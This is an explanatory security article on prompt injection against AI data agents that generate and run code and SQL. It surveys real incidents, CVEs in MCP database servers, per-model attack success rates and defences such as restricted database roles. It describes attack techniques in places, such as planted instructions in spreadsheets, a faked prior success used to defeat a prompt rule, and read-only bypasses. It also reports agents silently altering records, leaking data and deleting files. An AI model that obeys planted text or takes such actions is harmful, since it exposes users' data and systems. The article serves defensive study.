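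One indicator, the flaw's EPSS score, did rise. EPSS is a statistical model that estimates the chance of attackers exploiting a flaw within the next 30 days. CVELogic's *CVE-2026-26030* (2026) gives a score of 2.85% in June, 2.77 percentage points higher than the day before. Wiz's figure of 0.089% is close to the level before the jump. Neither page explains the change, and the score is a forecast, not evidence of an attack. Together, the records suggest a very dangerous flaw with no known victims, in a component that probably few public services relied on.

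### What a typed field guarantees

A tool schema lists the tools the model can call, their parameters and the type each value must have. If the framework enforces the schema, the model can't invent a tool or send a list where the tool expects text. But `search_hotels` accepts any string as a city, and an attacker's code is also a string, so a type check would have let it through.

Narrower types can give more protection. A whole number can't contain a quotation mark, and a fixed list of cities excludes any other value, as long as trusted code enforces the list rather than just showing it to the model. Neither works for a field that has to hold free text, such as a hotel name or a comment about a delivery.

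For free text, the safer approach is to keep the value out of the source code:

```python
lambda x: x.city == city
```

Here `city` is a variable. Python parses the lambda before it looks up the value, so a quotation mark in the value can't change the code, just as a parameterised query keeps a value out of a SQL command. Semantic Kernel's earlier search interface also kept values separate from code, since developers passed the field and the value as separate arguments, as in `equal_to("category", "AI")`. In June 2025, Microsoft (2025) promoted lambda filters as a cleaner, "type-safe" replacement that would let a code editor catch mistakes as developers typed. That description fits a lambda that a developer writes by hand, but an editor can't check one that the framework assembles from text at runtime.

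Microsoft advises treating every tool parameter that the model can influence as if an attacker had written it. The same post describes a second example, CVE-2026-25592, in which the model could choose where trusted code saved a file. Microsoft also says it has found structurally similar flaws in other widely used agent frameworks and promises to describe them in later posts. It doesn't name the frameworks, so their users can't tell from the May post what to patch.

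They can still look for the pattern in their own code. The retailer's template, `df.query("quarter == '{quarter}'")`, has it. In pandas, a developer can instead write `df.query("quarter == @quarter")`, where `@` refers to a Python variable. The supplier's text could then make the search return the wrong rows or none, but it could not add an operation to the query.

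## How does this differ from prompt injection that changes only text?

Suppose the extra operation in the supplier's note is to double the amounts for the South region and save the table. A chatbot that only writes summaries could not change the file, but it might treat the doubling as a correction and report that South sold most. A data agent that complied would write a line of pandas that doubles the figures and saves them over the company's sales file, and the server would run it. If the code doubled the figures in a copy of the table, the analyst would still get the correct answer, "North", but every later report would draw on a false file.

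### What changes when the output runs

A person who reads the chatbot's summary can doubt the figure, check it or ignore it, but Python runs whatever valid code it receives. Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2025) draw this contrast in *Your AI, My Shell* for coding editors, in which a model writes software and runs commands on the developer's machine. They describe it as a shift from content security to system security, and therefore counted an attack as successful only if the editor ran the unauthorised command. They planted 314 instructions in files of coding rules, and success rates ranged from 41% to 84%. The editors had permission to run commands without confirmation, so these figures describe systems in which nobody reviewed the model's output first.

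Text also carries no permissions. Whoever believes the false summary can do only what their own account allows. Generated code runs with the permissions of the process that executes it, so a supplier with no account at the retailer can use those permissions. Microsoft (2025) lists unintended actions with the user's credentials among the possible effects of indirect injection. Sometimes the identity used belongs to someone outside the conversation. GCVE's *Improper Neutralization of Input Used for LLM Prompting in GitLab* (2026) describes a flaw that could have let one signed-in user inject text into an AI agent's instructions and cause commands that the system attributed to other users, which would have misled anyone investigating from the logs.

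The analyst can check a false summary against the table before acting on it, but code may do damage before the answer appears. An approval step should help, though the results from three spreadsheet assistants are discouraging. The security company PromptArmor hid instructions in white text in imported tables, much like the supplier's note. Its report *Ramp's Sheets AI Exfiltrates Financials* describes how Ramp's assistant then inserted a formula that requested an image from the attacker's server, with confidential figures appended to the address. The assistant did not ask for approval before inserting the formula, which is a small program that the spreadsheet runs immediately.

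Claude for Excel asked for approval, but PromptArmor found that the request was labelled "Add visualization" and mentioned only setting a cell range. PromptArmor also reported that ChatGPT for Google Sheets ran an attacker's script even when the user had turned off automatic edits. Ramp fixed its flaw in March 2026. Anthropic now shows the full formula in a red warning when the formula could contact an outside server, which helps if the user reads it and notices a strange address.

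Code can also outlast the conversation. In the second Semantic Kernel flaw that Microsoft described, an attacker could have the model write a program inside an isolated container and save it to the host machine's Startup folder. Windows would run it the next time the user signed in. Text can also persist if an application stores it in an agent's long-term memory. In *From Prompt Injection to Web Exploitation*, Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian (2026) construct a scenario in which a malicious web page stores a false payment address in an assistant's memory, and the assistant presents it as fact in a later session.

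Software patches work better against code execution than against false sentences. Microsoft closed the route to the Startup folder mainly by removing one source-code marker that had accidentally made the file-saving function available to the model as a tool. No similar edit would stop a model from writing "South". In *Shifting from Injection to Interaction*, Singh, Abuadbba and colleagues (2026) compared ten common LLM risks with CWE, a standard catalogue of software weaknesses. They found equivalents for unsafe handling of a model's output but none for misinformation, which they attribute to how models generate text rather than to faulty code.

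A patch can't undo an earlier attack, however. Microsoft advises users to look for signs of intrusion during the whole time they ran a vulnerable version, such as unexpected programs that the agent's process started. If they find any, they should replace every password and access token that the agent could reach.

### When text alone does damage

The difference is less clear in practice because many programs act on text when they display it. When a chat window shows an image, the browser requests it from the address in the model's reply. If a planted instruction makes the model write an address on the attacker's server with private data in it, that request sends the data to the attacker without the attacker having to run any code. Willison (2025) identifies three conditions for this kind of leak: the system can read private data, it reads an attacker's text, and it can send data out.

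All three were present in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that can search a user's emails and files. *EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral) analyses an attack that needed one crafted email and no click from the victim. The attack evaded a classifier meant to catch injections, then leaked data through an image that loaded automatically.

The Next Web's *A single click on a Microsoft link could have drained your inbox* describes SearchLeak, a later attack on Copilot that the security company Varonis demonstrated and Microsoft disclosed in June 2026. The link contained an instruction to search the victim's mailbox and put what Copilot found, such as a security code, into an image address. Microsoft's safeguard turned such markup into harmless text only after the model had finished its reply, but the browser displayed the reply as it arrived and had already requested the image. The attacker could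 obtain anything the victim had permission to read. Microsoft has fixed both flaws and reports no malicious use of SearchLeak.

In these cases, attackers needed only text to exploit the victim's permissions before anyone could intervene. A false figure can also cost more than an attacker's program. Suppose the retailer's agent runs its code in a container with no network connection and only a temporary copy of the table. The supplier's operation doubles the South figures in that copy, which is deleted with the container. But if a buyer relies on the chatbot's false summary and sends a season's stock to the wrong region, the retailer loses money.

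### Why bound parameters work for SQL injection

In classic SQL injection, an attacker types something into a web form that the database treats as part of a command. Programmers can escape the input, which means marking its special characters as ordinary text, or they can use a parameterised query, which leaves a gap for a bound parameter:

```sql
SELECT region, SUM(amount) AS total
FROM sales
WHERE quarter = ?
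GROUP BY region;
```

Whatever the attacker types for the quarter, the database only compares it with the values in that column, because a programmer wrote the query and decided in advance that only the quarter could vary.

A data agent has no such programmer, because the model writes the whole statement. If the supplier's note leads the model to add the customer table to the query, the result is ordinary SQL, with no stray quotation mark to escape and nothing to show which words came from the analyst's question and which from the note. Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian therefore consider bound parameters necessary for values that a user controls, but insufficient when a model generates the structure of the query. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) recommends letting the model propose a query but having a validator and a policy engine decide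 whether it runs.

Developers also can't separate instructions from data earlier, inside the prompt, because a model receives both as one sequence of tokens. David C therefore thinks the comparison with SQL injection is dangerous, since it encourages developers to look for an equivalent of the bound parameter. He prefers to call the model an "inherently confusable deputy". In computer security, a confused deputy is a program that an outsider tricks into using its privileges on their behalf. Developers can repair an ordinary confused deputy, but he argues that they can't fully repair a language model and should limit what it can do.

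The analogy still holds where the model supplies only a value, as in the Semantic Kernel hotel search. A programmer wrote the rest of the expression, so keeping the value separate restores the boundary between code and data. But binding protects only the structure of a query. Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian cite a shop's chatbot that took an order number from the conversation and looked it up without checking who was asking. A stranger could give another customer's order number and receive that customer's address. Binding would not have prevented this, because the order number was a valid value.

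According to David C, SQL injection peaked around 2010, when many websites depended on SQL and few had protected themselves, and it took a decade of breaches to bring about safer defaults. He fears a similar wave of attacks as companies add language models to most of their applications.

### Old web flaws with a model in the middle

Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian extend the comparison to eight classes of web vulnerability. In what they call an LLM-mediated web attack, the attacker's text passes through a model before reaching a component that was already unsafe, such as a database that accepts any query. The model usually doesn't create the flaw, but it gives the attacker a new way to reach it. They found documented examples for five of the classes and constructed examples for the other three by analogy. Their framework excludes attacks in which the model writes program code, so it covers the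 SQL version of the supplier's attack but not the pandas version.

Their experiment covers one class, server-side request forgery, in which an attacker makes a server send a request to a destination the attacker can't reach. They built TicketOracle, a concert website with an assistant that could fetch any web address, and deliberately left out any check on the address. The same server had an administrative interface that accepted requests only from the server itself. In the direct attacks, the user gave the assistant a forbidden address and tried to persuade it to fetch it. In the indirect attack, the instruction was in a concert review that the assistant read while answering an honest user. The table reports the indirect attack only with a hardened prompt, which listed the permitted addresses and told the model to refuse all others. Each figure is the number of successes in ten trials.

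| Model | Probe a port | Read user records | Delete or change data | Request with an empty reply | Planted review, hardened prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 7 | 0 |
| Qwen3 Coder 480B | 9 | 10 | 10 | 7 | 0 |
| Gemini 3 Pro Preview | 0 | 7 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-oss 120B | 3 | 0 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
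| GPT-5.2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The application was the same in every direct test, so the difference between 40 successes in 40 trials and none came from the choice of model. The zeros are limited evidence of safety because each set of ten trials took place in a single conversation, where an early refusal could influence later ones. Even ten independent failures would be compatible with a true success rate of about 26%, since 0.74¹⁰ is roughly 0.05. Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian also chose not to refine their prompts against the models that resisted.

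The hardened prompt stopped every direct attack, but it relied on the model to apply the list of permitted addresses. When the planted review falsely announced an addition to the list, Llama fetched the forbidden page all ten times. The indirect attack had worked on Llama six times in ten without the hardened prompt, and Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian conclude that hardening amplified it. That conclusion seems too strong, because they also added text to the review for the hardened test, which could explain the increase. The result does show that injected text can mislead a model about a list in its prompt. If the code that fetches the page had checked the same list, it would have blocked the address whatever the model decided.

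### Is the model at fault, or the application?

In 2026, Microsoft said that the model "isn't the issue". In its view, the model turns language into tool calls as designed, and the vulnerability lies in frameworks and tools that trust the result. This fits the two Semantic Kernel flaws, which were both mistakes in ordinary code. A year earlier, Microsoft had described indirect injection as the model misinterpreting data as instructions, which sounds more like a fault in the model. The two accounts are compatible, because an attack on a data agent works only if the model misreads data as instructions and the framework or tool trusts its output.

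The best evidence for a fault in the model comes from *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* by Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026). They trained classifiers to detect, from a model's internal activity, which source it was attributing a piece of text to, such as the user or a tool. They found that writing style could outweigh the label that marks the source in the prompt, so the model attributed web page text to the user when it sounded like a user. In 1,000 attempts to make an agent leak data, attacks succeeded 2% of the time where this confusion was lowest and 70% where it was highest. MITRE's *Improper Neutralization of Input Used for LLM Prompting* instead attributes the weakness to the way a product constructs its prompts. If Ye and colleagues are right, better labels can only partly solve the problem, because present models don't reliably follow them.

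We can test the two positions by imagining a perfect repair of each part. If a model never followed instructions from a document or a table, the supplier's note would fail, both as a false summary and as code. But a malicious user could still ask for harmful code directly, as in the attacks on PandasAI and Langroid, because the model is meant to follow the user's instructions. The model could also still make mistakes by accident, so an application that runs whatever it receives would be dangerous even without an attacker. Liu and colleagues mention users of the coding editor Cursor who reported that it tried to delete everything on their computers during normal work.

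Now suppose the model stays the same, but the application blocks every forbidden operation and all access to data that the user may not see. The supplier can no longer take over the server or overwrite the sales file. But the model can still write a permitted query that counts South twice, or ignore a correct result and report a false one. Permission checks can't catch this, because the analyst is allowed to ask for any of those calculations.

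Microsoft has the better argument about code execution, because a sound application would prevent the damage even if the model obeyed every planted instruction. False answers, however, are mostly the fault of the model, or of the decision to rely on it. Microsoft's advice to distrust the model's output is also harder to follow in a data agent than in a hotel search, which can treat a city name as plain text. A data agent has to run the query that the model wrote to produce an answer.

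## Does writing SQL instead of Python remove the risk?

Writing SQL instead of Python removes part of the risk. A SQL query can read, combine and change tables, but the core language has no command for opening a web address or starting a program. Databases also check each query against their own record of which accounts may read or change which tables. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues therefore think that running generated SQL needs less sandboxing than running generated Python. If the retailer's agent could write only SQL, the supplier could no longer reach the pickle loader or the `os` module through pandas.

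But both advantages depend on how the database is set up. Most engines add features well beyond the core language, and permissions protect the retailer only if the agent's account has few of them. An attacker can also do plenty of harm with ordinary SQL.

### What a hijacked model can do with ordinary SQL

Suppose the retailer has loaded the supplier's spreadsheet into its `sales` table, and the agent uses one database account for all staff. If the model follows a note planted in the spreadsheet, it could write a valid query on the payroll table, and the database would run it because that account can read payroll.

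A user can also work out a protected figure from queries that the rules permit. In an example from Wang and colleagues, a user asks for the total tax across all regions, then for the total across all regions except North. North has a single taxpayer, so subtracting the second total from the first gives that person's tax. Table permissions can't prevent this, because the user is allowed to see both totals.

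A database account with write access gives an attacker more options. *Defense in Depth for MCP Servers* (2025), from the database host Supabase, describes an attack that General Analysis demonstrated. The attacker put instructions in a text field. When a developer used an AI agent to read that field, the agent fetched private data and wrote it to a field the attacker could see. The database had row-level security, which limits the rows each account can read, but the agent's account was exempt. Willison points out that a read-only connection would have removed the attacker's way of getting the data out. The model could still have read the private tables and put their contents in an answer.

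Finally, a query can overload the server. Joining two tables without a proper condition pairs every row of one with every row of the other. Wang and colleagues made LAMBDA, one of the open-source agents they tested, do this with two tables of 13.8 million rows each, which gives about 190 trillion pairs. LAMBDA had no way to cancel a query, so it stopped responding for 30 minutes. Eight of the 25 requests designed to produce one very resource-intensive query ran past the 30-minute limit.

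The supplier might not even need to write an instruction. Wang and colleagues note that a join can take far more computation if a few values are repeated many times in the column that links the two tables. If one product code appears in 100,000 rows of each table, an ordinary query that joins the tables on product code produces 10 billion pairs for that product alone.

### When SQL reaches the operating system

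PostgreSQL, a widely used open-source database engine, has a `COPY` command that moves data between a table and a file. It can also pass data to or from a program. According to official documentation that Janes quoted on a PostgreSQL mailing list, the database server itself runs that program. Only superusers, which are exempt from nearly all permission checks, and accounts with the `pg_execute_server_program` role can use `COPY` this way.

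This role and two similar ones, for reading and writing files on the server, were added in version 11. Paquier (2018) explains that they let administrators give ordinary accounts abilities that only superusers used to have. begriffs' *predefined-roles.txt*, a copy of the documentation, warns that all three bypass the database's permission checks on file access and could be used to become a superuser. No account has these roles until an administrator grants them.

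Remizov (2025), in *[PATCH] Add enable_copy_program GUC to control COPY PROGRAM*, proposed a server setting to turn off `COPY PROGRAM`, even for superusers. Chavez (2025), in *Support a`--with-copy-program` compile flag*, made a similar proposal, and the PostgreSQL developer Heikki Linnakangas replied that superusers have many other ways to reach the operating system, so there is no security boundary to defend. If he is right, turning off one command gives little protection when an agent connects as a superuser.

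Other engines have comparable features, with different defaults:

| Feature | What it reaches | Who can use it | Default |
|---|---|---|---|
| PostgreSQL, `COPY` with a program | Programs on the server | Superusers and accounts with `pg_execute_server_program` | On for those accounts |
| PostgreSQL, server files | Any file the database process can reach | Superusers and accounts with the file roles | On for those accounts |
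| PostgreSQL, functions in Python | Everything Python can do | Only superusers can create them, but other accounts can usually call them | Not installed |
| SQLite, loadable extensions | Compiled code from a file | Any query, once the application enables them | Off |
| SQLite, `ATTACH` | Other database files, including new ones | Any query | On |
| SQL Server, `xp_cmdshell` | Operating system commands | Administrators and accounts they authorise | Off |

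SQLite needs particular care because it runs inside the application and has no user accounts, so the agent can't be given a restricted role. A Python program can also register its own functions for SQLite queries to call, and a carelessly written function could let a query run code, as the pandas tools do. SQL Server disables `xp_cmdshell` by default, but an administrator can turn it on with SQL commands, so the default offers little protection if the agent connects as an administrator.

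### The first prompt-to-SQL experiments

*From Prompt Injections to SQL Injection Attacks* (Pedro, Carreira and colleagues, 2025) examines prompt-to-SQL injection, in which a prompt makes a model write harmful SQL. The paper first appeared in 2023, and a software engineering conference published it in 2025 under a new title. The researchers built a job-listings website with a chatbot that used LangChain 0.0.189, GPT-3.5 and PostgreSQL. The chatbot's account could run any statement on any table, so the model was the only safeguard. LangChain offered a "chain", which writes one query per question, and an "agent", which can write several. The researchers ran each attack 30 times.

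With LangChain's default prompt, the chatbot deleted the users table, changed someone's phone number and listed everyone's details every time it was asked to. These requests barely count as attacks, because nothing in the prompt forbade them.

The researchers then added rules to the prompt. One allowed only queries that read data. A request to ignore the earlier instructions failed, but it succeeded in every run once the researchers added a fake record showing that the same request had already worked. Another rule limited each user to their own data. When user 1 asked for user 2's email address, the model wrote a query that required the row to belong to both users, which returned nothing. When the attacker claimed to be user 2, the model dropped the restriction in every run.

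In two more attacks, the attacker planted text in a job description and an honest user triggered it. The first made the chatbot report that there were no jobs. It worked in every run of the chain and 60% of runs of the agent, without any harmful SQL. The second made the model replace another user's email address with the attacker's, then answer the original question as if nothing had happened. It needed two queries, so it worked only on the agent, where it succeeded in every run. The researchers' sample code logs in as `postgres`, normally the superuser, so an attacker could probably have run programs too, though they didn't test this.

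The researchers repeated the attacks on six other models: GPT-4, PaLM 2, Llama 2, Vicuna, Guanaco and Tulu. GPT-4 was the most resistant and didn't carry out the email attack. PaLM 2 and Llama 2 changed the address but mentioned it in the answer or kept repeating the update. Guanaco and Tulu made too many mistakes to run the agent. The researchers had to simplify most of their prompts for the other models and reported success rates only for GPT-3.5, so the comparison doesn't show how often the attacks would work on the other six.

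They then tested four defences on a bookstore application with about two million reviews. Giving the database account read-only access stopped every attack that changed data, including the email attack. To stop users from reading other people's rows, they wrote a parser that replaces each protected table in a query with a subquery containing only the user's own rows. Rewriting a query this way took about two milliseconds. Loading the user's data into the prompt in advance also worked, but is practical only for small amounts.

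The fourth defence was a second model that inspected query results for planted instructions. It added about 0.4 seconds per question and was the only defence that stopped the false report about jobs. The researchers admit that planted text can fool this model too. They tested the defences only against their original seven attacks, not against new ones designed to get past them.

### Tests on newer models

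All seven of those models are now old. Wang and colleagues' 2026 tests include what they call query injection, in which an attacker plants SQL in a cell or column comment and the agent copies it into its next query. They ran 25 cases on the open-source agent DB-GPT with each of four models. The attack succeeded in 48% of cases with GPT-5.2, 44% with Claude Sonnet 4.6, and 24% with both Gemini 3 Flash and DeepSeek-V3.2. An attack counted as successful if it had any unauthorised effect, even one confined to a single answer.

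The same experiments also tested planted Python and shell commands. With DeepSeek-V3.2, this planted code succeeded 68% of the time, far more often than planted SQL. With GPT-5.2, it succeeded only 16% of the time, a third of the rate for SQL. Choosing SQL therefore doesn't reliably make a model harder to hijack. Its advantage comes from the database's limits on what a hijacked model can do.

Among the commercial services, query injection worked in none of the 25 cases on Databricks and in 24% of cases on Google's BigQuery. Databricks' refusals often cited a security or product policy. The Databricks result is encouraging, but even 25 independent failures would be compatible with a true success rate of about 11%, and these cases were less informative than independent trials because they applied five templates to five databases.

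### Read-only servers that could write

Many developers connect a model to a database through a tool server, a program that gives the model a few named actions, such as running a query. These servers usually follow the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting models to tools. Several were advertised as read-only but failed to enforce that restriction.

Datadog Security Labs' *MCP vulnerability case study* (2025) examines Anthropic's reference server for PostgreSQL. The server ran each of the model's queries inside a read-only transaction, in which PostgreSQL rejects writes, and then cancelled the transaction. But it accepted several statements in one query, separated by semicolons. An attacker could therefore start with the standard command for ending a transaction, and the statements after it would run with the database account's full permissions.

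A restricted account would have blocked the writes, but Datadog found that an attacker could still have made other users' queries fail. The server reused its connections, so a setting that one query changed could affect the next. If an attacker reduced the time limit to one millisecond, almost every later query on that connection would fail. Datadog's patch sends each query as a prepared statement, which can't contain more than one command, and closes the connection after every call.

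An independent researcher reported the flaw in November 2024, eight days after the server's release. Anthropic fixed the source code in May 2025 and archived the project the same day, but the downloadable package remained unpatched. In August 2025, it still had about 21,000 downloads a week.

Node.js Security found the same flaw in a server from the database company Xata. OSV's *CVE-2025-59333* describes a server from ExecuteAutomation that checked only whether the text began with `SELECT`, the command for reading data, so anything could follow the first statement. Akamai found the same kind of check in a server for the Apache Pinot database. Even when it works as intended, this check doesn't stop a query from reading tables the user isn't allowed to see.

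AWS used a blocklist in its PostgreSQL server. AWS's *CVE-2026-85787* (2026) reports that the list was incomplete, which let attackers change data in read-only mode. HOL's *CVE-2026-85787* (2026) identifies the gap as `set_config`, a function that can change a database setting from inside an ordinary `SELECT`.

Five days later, the company disclosed a more serious flaw. AWS's *CVE-2026-87911* (2026) explains that an attacker could run operating system commands on the database machine by planting a `COPY` statement in content that the server processes for an authorised user. The supplier could plant text this way. The attack worked only on databases that customers managed themselves, and only if the agent's account was a superuser or had `pg_execute_server_program`. Version 1.1.7 fixed both flaws, and HOL dates it to 25 June, about ten weeks before the first announcement.

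A parser can also leave gaps. Forkast reports that attackers could make another server, Postgres MCP Pro, read files on the database machine despite its restricted mode. *MCP Servers for SQL* (Vivek, 2026) describes tests in which the researcher Maximilian Hildebrand bypassed read-only mode in 14 servers and reached remote code execution in at least one case. That account needs some caution because Vivek's company sells a competing product and the article misdates Datadog's report by eight months. However, the causes it lists match those in the other disclosures, namely incomplete blocklists, several statements in one query, and values pasted into SQL.

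### Limits inside the database

All of these servers tried to enforce the limit before the query reached the database. AWS considers a database role with minimal permissions the strongest control, because the database enforces it on any SQL it receives. Developers could go further and let the model choose only from queries they have written in advance, but *Please Don't Kill My Vibe* (2025) objects that they would have to predict all the data future tasks might need.

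Suppose the retailer's `sales` table also has a `division` column, and the analyst may see only the grocery division. In PostgreSQL, an administrator could write:

```sql
CREATE ROLE grocery_agent LOGIN;
ALTER ROLE grocery_agent SET default_transaction_read_only = on;
ALTER ROLE grocery_agent SET statement_timeout = '5s';

CREATE VIEW grocery_sales WITH (security_barrier) AS
SELECT region, quarter, amount
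FROM sales
WHERE division = 'grocery';

GRANT SELECT ON grocery_sales TO grocery_agent;
```

A view is a stored query that people can use like a table. The agent's account can read this view but not the `sales` table behind it. The `security_barrier` option makes PostgreSQL filter by division before it applies any conditions in the model's query that might reveal hidden rows. The application chooses the account based on the analyst's login, sends each query as a prepared statement and then closes the connection. The model can still answer the original question by querying `grocery_sales` instead of `sales`.

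| Limit | What it stops | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Account that can only read the view | Changing or deleting sales data, reading payroll, reading server files, starting programs | Any query on the view |
| View of one division without the notes | Reading other divisions' sales or the supplier's note | Combining permitted totals, wrong calculations |
| One statement per call, new connection each time | Ending the read-only transaction to write, changing settings for later users | A harmful query in a single statement |
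| Five-second time limit | One enormous join | Many short queries |

The limits also support one another. The time limit and the read-only setting are defaults, which a query can change with `set_config`. But a new time limit normally applies from the next statement, so changing it has no effect when each connection runs only one statement. The read-only setting adds a second layer of protection against stored functions that run with their owner's permissions, which the agent's account may be able to call.

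Vivek instead suggests that the application store the customer's identity in a session setting and the database filter rows by it. This avoids creating an account for every group of users, but PostgreSQL lets any account change such a setting, and a single `SELECT` can do so by calling `set_config`. An agent that can write any query could therefore switch to another customer's identity. Filtering rows by database account avoids this problem.

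None of these limits controls how many queries the agent writes. In Wang and colleagues' tests, attempts to make an agent search repeatedly succeeded in 80% of cases on Databricks, although that service blocked every query injection. The application needs its own cap on queries and model calls per question.

The view also keeps the supplier's note from the model only because it omits the `notes` column. If the analyst wants to ask about late deliveries, the administrator has to put that column back, and the note can reach the model again. The model could then misreport grocery sales, but it couldn't change them through this account. But if the agent passes the query result to Python to draw a chart, as Vanna did, the note may influence code that runs outside the database, where none of these permissions apply. *Reimagining Text-to-SQL* (2026), a survey of systems that turn questions into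 queries, says that developers must sandbox this step.

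## How common are these flaws, and how often do attacks succeed?

Counting the programs that have a path from the model's reply to a sink such as `exec` does not measure how often attacks on working systems succeed. A data agent with such a path may still be hard to attack, because the model usually ignores text like the supplier's note. An attack may also succeed without such a path if the agent repeats a false figure from the note.

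### Tracing model output to a sink

Researchers usually look for these paths with taint tracking. An analyst labels data that an attacker could have influenced as tainted, and a tool follows it through the program's variables and functions. The tool raises an alarm if tainted data reaches a sink without passing through code that makes it safe. Static tools read the source code, while dynamic tools observe the program as it runs.

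Taint analysis can't follow data through a language model on its own, because nothing in the source code connects the prompt to the reply. The analyst has to configure the analysis tool to treat every reply as tainted. Python makes the data harder to trace because an agent often looks up its next tool by a name that the model returned, so the source code doesn't show which function will run.

*Demystifying RCE Vulnerabilities in LLM-Integrated Apps*, by Liu, Deng and colleagues (ACM CCS security conference, 2024), used a simpler method. Its tool, LLMSmith, started from three Python functions that run code or commands and traced their callers back until it reached a function that an application developer would use. It followed calls but not data, so it took only about 20 seconds to analyze 11 frameworks. The researchers then checked by hand whether an attacker could control what was passed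 to the three starting functions.

LLMSmith found 51 chains of calls, and 44 of them could run arbitrary code. The researchers counted 20 vulnerabilities, of which 19 allowed remote code execution and one let an attacker read and write files. Five were in LangChain and three in PandasAI. Auto-GPT, an early general-purpose agent, had two chains but no vulnerability, because it ran generated code in a Docker container.

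The team also collected 51 applications that seemed to use the vulnerable functions and attacked them through their ordinary chat interfaces. A model with no Python interpreter can invent plausible output for a command, so the researchers first asked each application to compute a hash, decode a scrambled string and do a long calculation. They continued only if it got at least two right. They then asked it to run a system command and, if that failed, added prompt injection and tricks for evading restrictions on Python. They broke into 17 applications, 16 through code execution and one through SQL injection.

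That is a third of the sample, but it doesn't show how common the flaw was across all LLM applications, because the team picked applications that looked vulnerable. The frameworks have changed a great deal since then, so the counts are now mostly of historical interest.

### What fuzzing found in 20 popular agents

*Make Agent Defeat Agent* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, USENIX Security 2025) combines static analysis with fuzzing, which runs a program on many inputs to see which ones make it fail. Fuzzing an agent requires sentences that get its model to select the right tool, whereas ordinary fuzzers change bits in a file.

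Their tool, AgentFuzz, has an LLM read the name of a function and write a matching request in English. For example, one agent had a tool whose name described a document search with a permission check. If the search text contained a certain phrase, the tool passed whatever followed a colon to `eval`. AgentFuzz runs the agent on the request and records which functions it reached. If the agent chose the wrong tool, the LLM rewords the request. If the agent chose the right tool but the request didn't meet a condition in the code, a mathematical solver finds a value that does, and AgentFuzz puts it in the request.

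AgentFuzz decides which request to develop next with a score:

F = 0.5S + 0.5/x − (0.2s + 0.1c)

Here S is an LLM's rating, from 0 to 10, of how close the functions reached are in meaning to the target. x is the distance left to the sink, s is how often AgentFuzz has already picked this request, and c is how often it has picked this chain of calls. S can add up to 5 points, while the distance term adds at most 0.5 once the sink is a step or more away, so closeness in meaning affects the score far more than distance does. AgentFuzz found 27 of its 34 flaws without S, and 19 without the LLM's opening requests.

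The 20 agents all offered a web service and had at least 1,000 stars on GitHub. They contained 828 calls to sinks. AgentFuzz exploited only 34 of these calls (about 4%), but they were spread across 14 of the agents (70%). A developer who has checked several uses of `eval` and found them harmless therefore can't conclude much about the rest.

The researchers reviewed a random sample of 83 of the 794 calls that AgentFuzz had cleared. An attacker couldn't control the input to 78 of them, and adequate checks protected another four. The remaining call was exploitable because the agent stored the attacker's text during one exchange and ran it during the next. The researchers counted 34 flaws found and one missed, which gave AgentFuzz a detection rate of 97%. That rate looks too high because it includes only the miss found in the sample. One miss in 83 suggests about ten among all 794 cleared calls,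 which would lower the rate to about 78%, though an estimate from a single case is very rough.

Liu, Zhang and colleagues also ran LLMSmith on the same agents. It found 10 real flaws and raised 332 false alarms. It missed most of the other flaws because its list of sinks was too short, and the rest because of Python's indirect calls. Estimates of how common these flaws are could therefore be far too high or too low if they rely on call chains alone.

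All 34 flaws could be exploited with harmful code, though 14 required prompt injection to get past the model's instructions or refusals and five required a way around restrictions on the code. The tests used GPT-4o, so a newer model might refuse more of the requests. The attacker was always a user typing into the agent, so the study doesn't show how many of these sinks an attacker could reach through a spreadsheet cell. The count covers only previously unknown flaws, so a program with a count of zero isn't necessarily safe. AgentFuzz found no new flaws in PandasAI or Vanna, though both had published CVEs.

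Other detectors include TaintP2X and *ChainFuzzer* (2026), which looks for flaws that span several of an agent's tools.

### Testing one's own agent

The retailer's developers could do a smaller version of this work. They would list their sinks, including the pandas functions `eval`, `query` and `read_pickle` and every call that sends SQL to a database. They would then mark the model's replies and tool arguments as tainted in a static analyser such as CodeQL, which AgentFuzz also uses, and inspect each path from them to a sink.

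Next they could replace the model with a stub that always returns a harmless marker, much as NVIDIA's team did with PandasAI, and check whether the marker runs. Python's audit hooks notify a program when certain sensitive operations happen, so the developers don't have to guess from the agent's answer. They could then restore the real model and add an instruction to the third row of a test spreadsheet, telling the model to write the marker. This second test also shows whether the model follows the instruction. Both tests should continue into a second conversation to catch flaws like the one AgentFuzz missed.

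*Make Agent Defeat Agent* (2025) is a public software archive containing the code for AgentFuzz and set-up instructions. In the study, testing took about three and a half processor hours per agent and cost at most $6.90 in model fees, but the researchers also had to adapt each agent by hand.

### How many published vulnerabilities need a model?

*Towards Demystifying and Repairing LLM-in-the-Loop Vulnerabilities* (Ma, Rong and colleagues, 2026) starts from 2,888 published vulnerabilities in 230 open-source components used to build AI systems. Five researchers read the records and kept 116 that they judged relevant to LLM systems, a set they call LiLCVE. Only 41 of these require a model to take part in the attack. The other 75 are ordinary software flaws in LLM products, such as a function that lets a user write files outside the intended folder.

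Twenty of the 41 flaws involve running code or expressions that the model generated, and seven involve running generated queries. In another seven, the model chooses a tool or its arguments, and the remaining seven involve displaying or parsing its output. About half of the 41 are rated critical, a much larger share than among the other 75. This is unsurprising because the standard scoring formula gives high scores to flaws that let an outsider run code.

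Forty-one out of 2,888 is 1.4%, which is better read as the share of known flaws that require a model than as the share of agents at risk. A CVE exists only if someone looked for the flaw, reported it and had the report accepted. LlamaIndex, for example, exempts its experimental package, which includes the Pandas Query Engine. Ma and colleagues also left out cases with too little evidence.

The researchers then tested whether AI coding tools could repair the flaws, pairing five repair programs with four models. A patch had to block several variants of the attack without breaking normal use. On average, the 20 combinations repaired 26% of the 41 flaws and 37% of the other 75. The best, OpenHands with GPT-5.2-Codex, repaired 22 of the 41, including 15 of the 20 that ran generated code. No combination repaired more than two of the seven query flaws.

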